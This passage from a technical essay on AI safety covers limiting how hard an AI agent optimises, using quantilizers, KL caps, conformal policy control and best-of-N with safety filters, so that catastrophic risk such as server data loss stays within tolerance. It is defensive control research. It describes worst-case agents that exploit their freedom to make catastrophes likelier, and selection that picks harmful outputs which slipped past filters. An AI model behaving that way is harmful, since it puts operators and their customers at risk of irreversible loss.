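These are worst cases, in which the system uses all its freedom to make catastrophes more likely. A developer could still guarantee the owner's tolerance with a KL limit, but with p at one in 100 million, the limit would have to be about 3.6 millionths of a nat. The quantilizer that picks from the top 1% meets the same tolerance with a divergence of 4.6 nats.

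### Setting the cap directly from data

The owner could also skip estimating p separately and choose the ratio cap from her operators' record. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this, which starts with a safe policy, such as imitating the operators, and an optimised policy that nobody has tested. For each action, it takes the smaller of the optimised policy's probability and β times the safe policy's probability, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. As β increases, the agent moves from the safe policy towards the optimised one.

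To choose β, the method reweights past decisions by how much more or less often the new policy would make them, as in importance sampling. It tests increasing values of β until one fails the risk test, then uses the previous value. Testing many policies separately and choosing the least conservative one that looks safe would favour policies whose estimated risk was too low by chance.

The risk test adds one imaginary decision to the record and assumes the worst about it, giving it the largest possible weight and the largest possible loss, B. Suppose the record contains n decisions by the safe policy and no violations, and let c be the resulting ratio cap after rescaling. The weights of the recorded decisions average about 1, so they add up to about n. The imaginary decision has weight c. With a tolerance of α, the test becomes

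B × c/(n + c) ≤ α, which gives c ≤ nα/(B − α).

For a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't, B is 1. When α is very small, the cap is about nα, the number of clean decisions multiplied by the tolerated harm probability. The owner needs 8 million clean decisions for a cap of 8, or 3 bits, and 100 million for 6.6 bits. The rule of three requires three times as many, but it gives a bound at 95% confidence, while this method aims to limit the average risk. The cap is nearly the same as if the owner estimated p as 1/(n + 2), the posterior mean under a uniform prior.

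Her company's 100,000 clean decisions would give a cap of 0.1. No policy can have a cap below 1, so the test fails and the method falls back to the safe policy. But Prinster and colleagues assume that the safe policy's risk is within the tolerance. 100,000 clean decisions are too few to show that for a tolerance of one in a million, so the owner would still need other evidence that imitation is safe enough.

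The method also uses information that p leaves out. A single data loss in the record roughly halves the cap if the optimised policy favours that action as strongly as the cap allows, but barely changes it if the policy would hardly ever take that action. The method can therefore allow more selection than a bound that covers every possible score, but the owner has to recalibrate whenever the score changes.

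The guarantee is also slightly weaker than the tolerance α. The average loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much β changes, in relative terms, when one past decision replaces another. For the server owner, the added term is practically ε itself, so ε would have to be well below one in a million. That seems very hard to achieve when a single data loss in the record can halve the cap. In practice, the method also approximates the weights, while the theorem assumes exact ones.

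So far, the method has worked at much higher levels of risk. In an active learning test, it kept constraint violations at a target of 20%. In a test on designing artificial sequences with a small language model, more than 80% of the outputs from uncontrolled policies soon violated the constraint. With tolerances above 60%, the controlled policies slightly outperformed the uncontrolled ones, probably because they wasted fewer attempts on invalid sequences. These results support the method for frequent, recoverable mistakes, but the number of clean decisions it needs is still the main obstacle to applying it to catastrophes.

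### When there is no budget

If p, with its uncertainty included, is at or above the tolerance, the owner can still try to change the numbers in the formula.

One option is to filter out harmful actions. If p is one in a million, a filter that stops 99% of them restores 6.6 bits, as long as it lets nearly all other actions through. If it also blocks half of all actions, the remaining ones, including the harmful ones it missed, become twice as likely, so it restores only 5.6 bits.

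The owner still needs a cap. Many systems draw N outputs, discard those that fail a safety filter, and return the one with the highest score. Wachi and colleagues show that this method can amplify the filter's mistakes. If 1% of draws are harmful, pass the filter and score higher than every safe output, the system returns a harmful output about 63% of the time with 100 draws and 99% of the time with 500. Choosing the best of N draws raises the probability of any action by at most a factor of N, so the owner can treat N as the ratio cap. If one draw in 100 million is harmful and passes the filter, she can allow 100 draws.

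Another option is to narrow the task. Suppose p is one in a million, but 95% of the losses happen in emergencies, which make up one decision in fifty. If people handle the emergencies, the rate in the agent's remaining work is about one in 20 million, and the agent has a selection budget of 4.3 bits. This works only if the agent can recognise an emergency in time and doesn't make emergencies more common.

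If the budget is small but not zero, she can concentrate selection where it is most useful. With p at one in 10 million, she can allow 3.3 bits on all 10,000 decisions a year. Or she can have the agent imitate in 9,900 of them, which uses about a tenth of the 1% yearly risk. The rest of the risk allows 9.8 bits on each of the other 100 decisions. She has to choose those 100 for their value without picking the most dangerous ones, since p would be higher for them.

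Accepting ten times as much risk adds 3.3 bits to the selection budget. The server owner would then face about a 10% chance of irreversible data loss each year instead of 1%. That is a legitimate choice if the benefits justify it, but her customers would bear much of the loss and should have a say. She should decide before she sees how many bits the agent needs, because a tolerance chosen to fit that number would not limit the agent.

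More evidence can increase the selection budget even if it leaves the median unchanged. Suppose p is the product of three independent, lognormal links with error factors of 3, 3 and 50. Reducing the last error factor to 5 would lower the mean enough to add 3.4 bits to the budget, while learning the other two links exactly would add only 0.6 bits. If the uncertain link is how often backups fail to restore, a few thousand test restores may help more than years of additional operator records. The tests could also show that the rate is worse than expected.

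If none of this leaves a budget, the agent should not select. It may still imitate if the imitator's own rate is within the owner's tolerance. If even that rate is too high, she should not deploy the agent. If her human operators' rate is also above her tolerance, keeping them does not solve the problem, and she needs better safeguards whether or not she uses an agent, such as an offline copy that no single command can erase.
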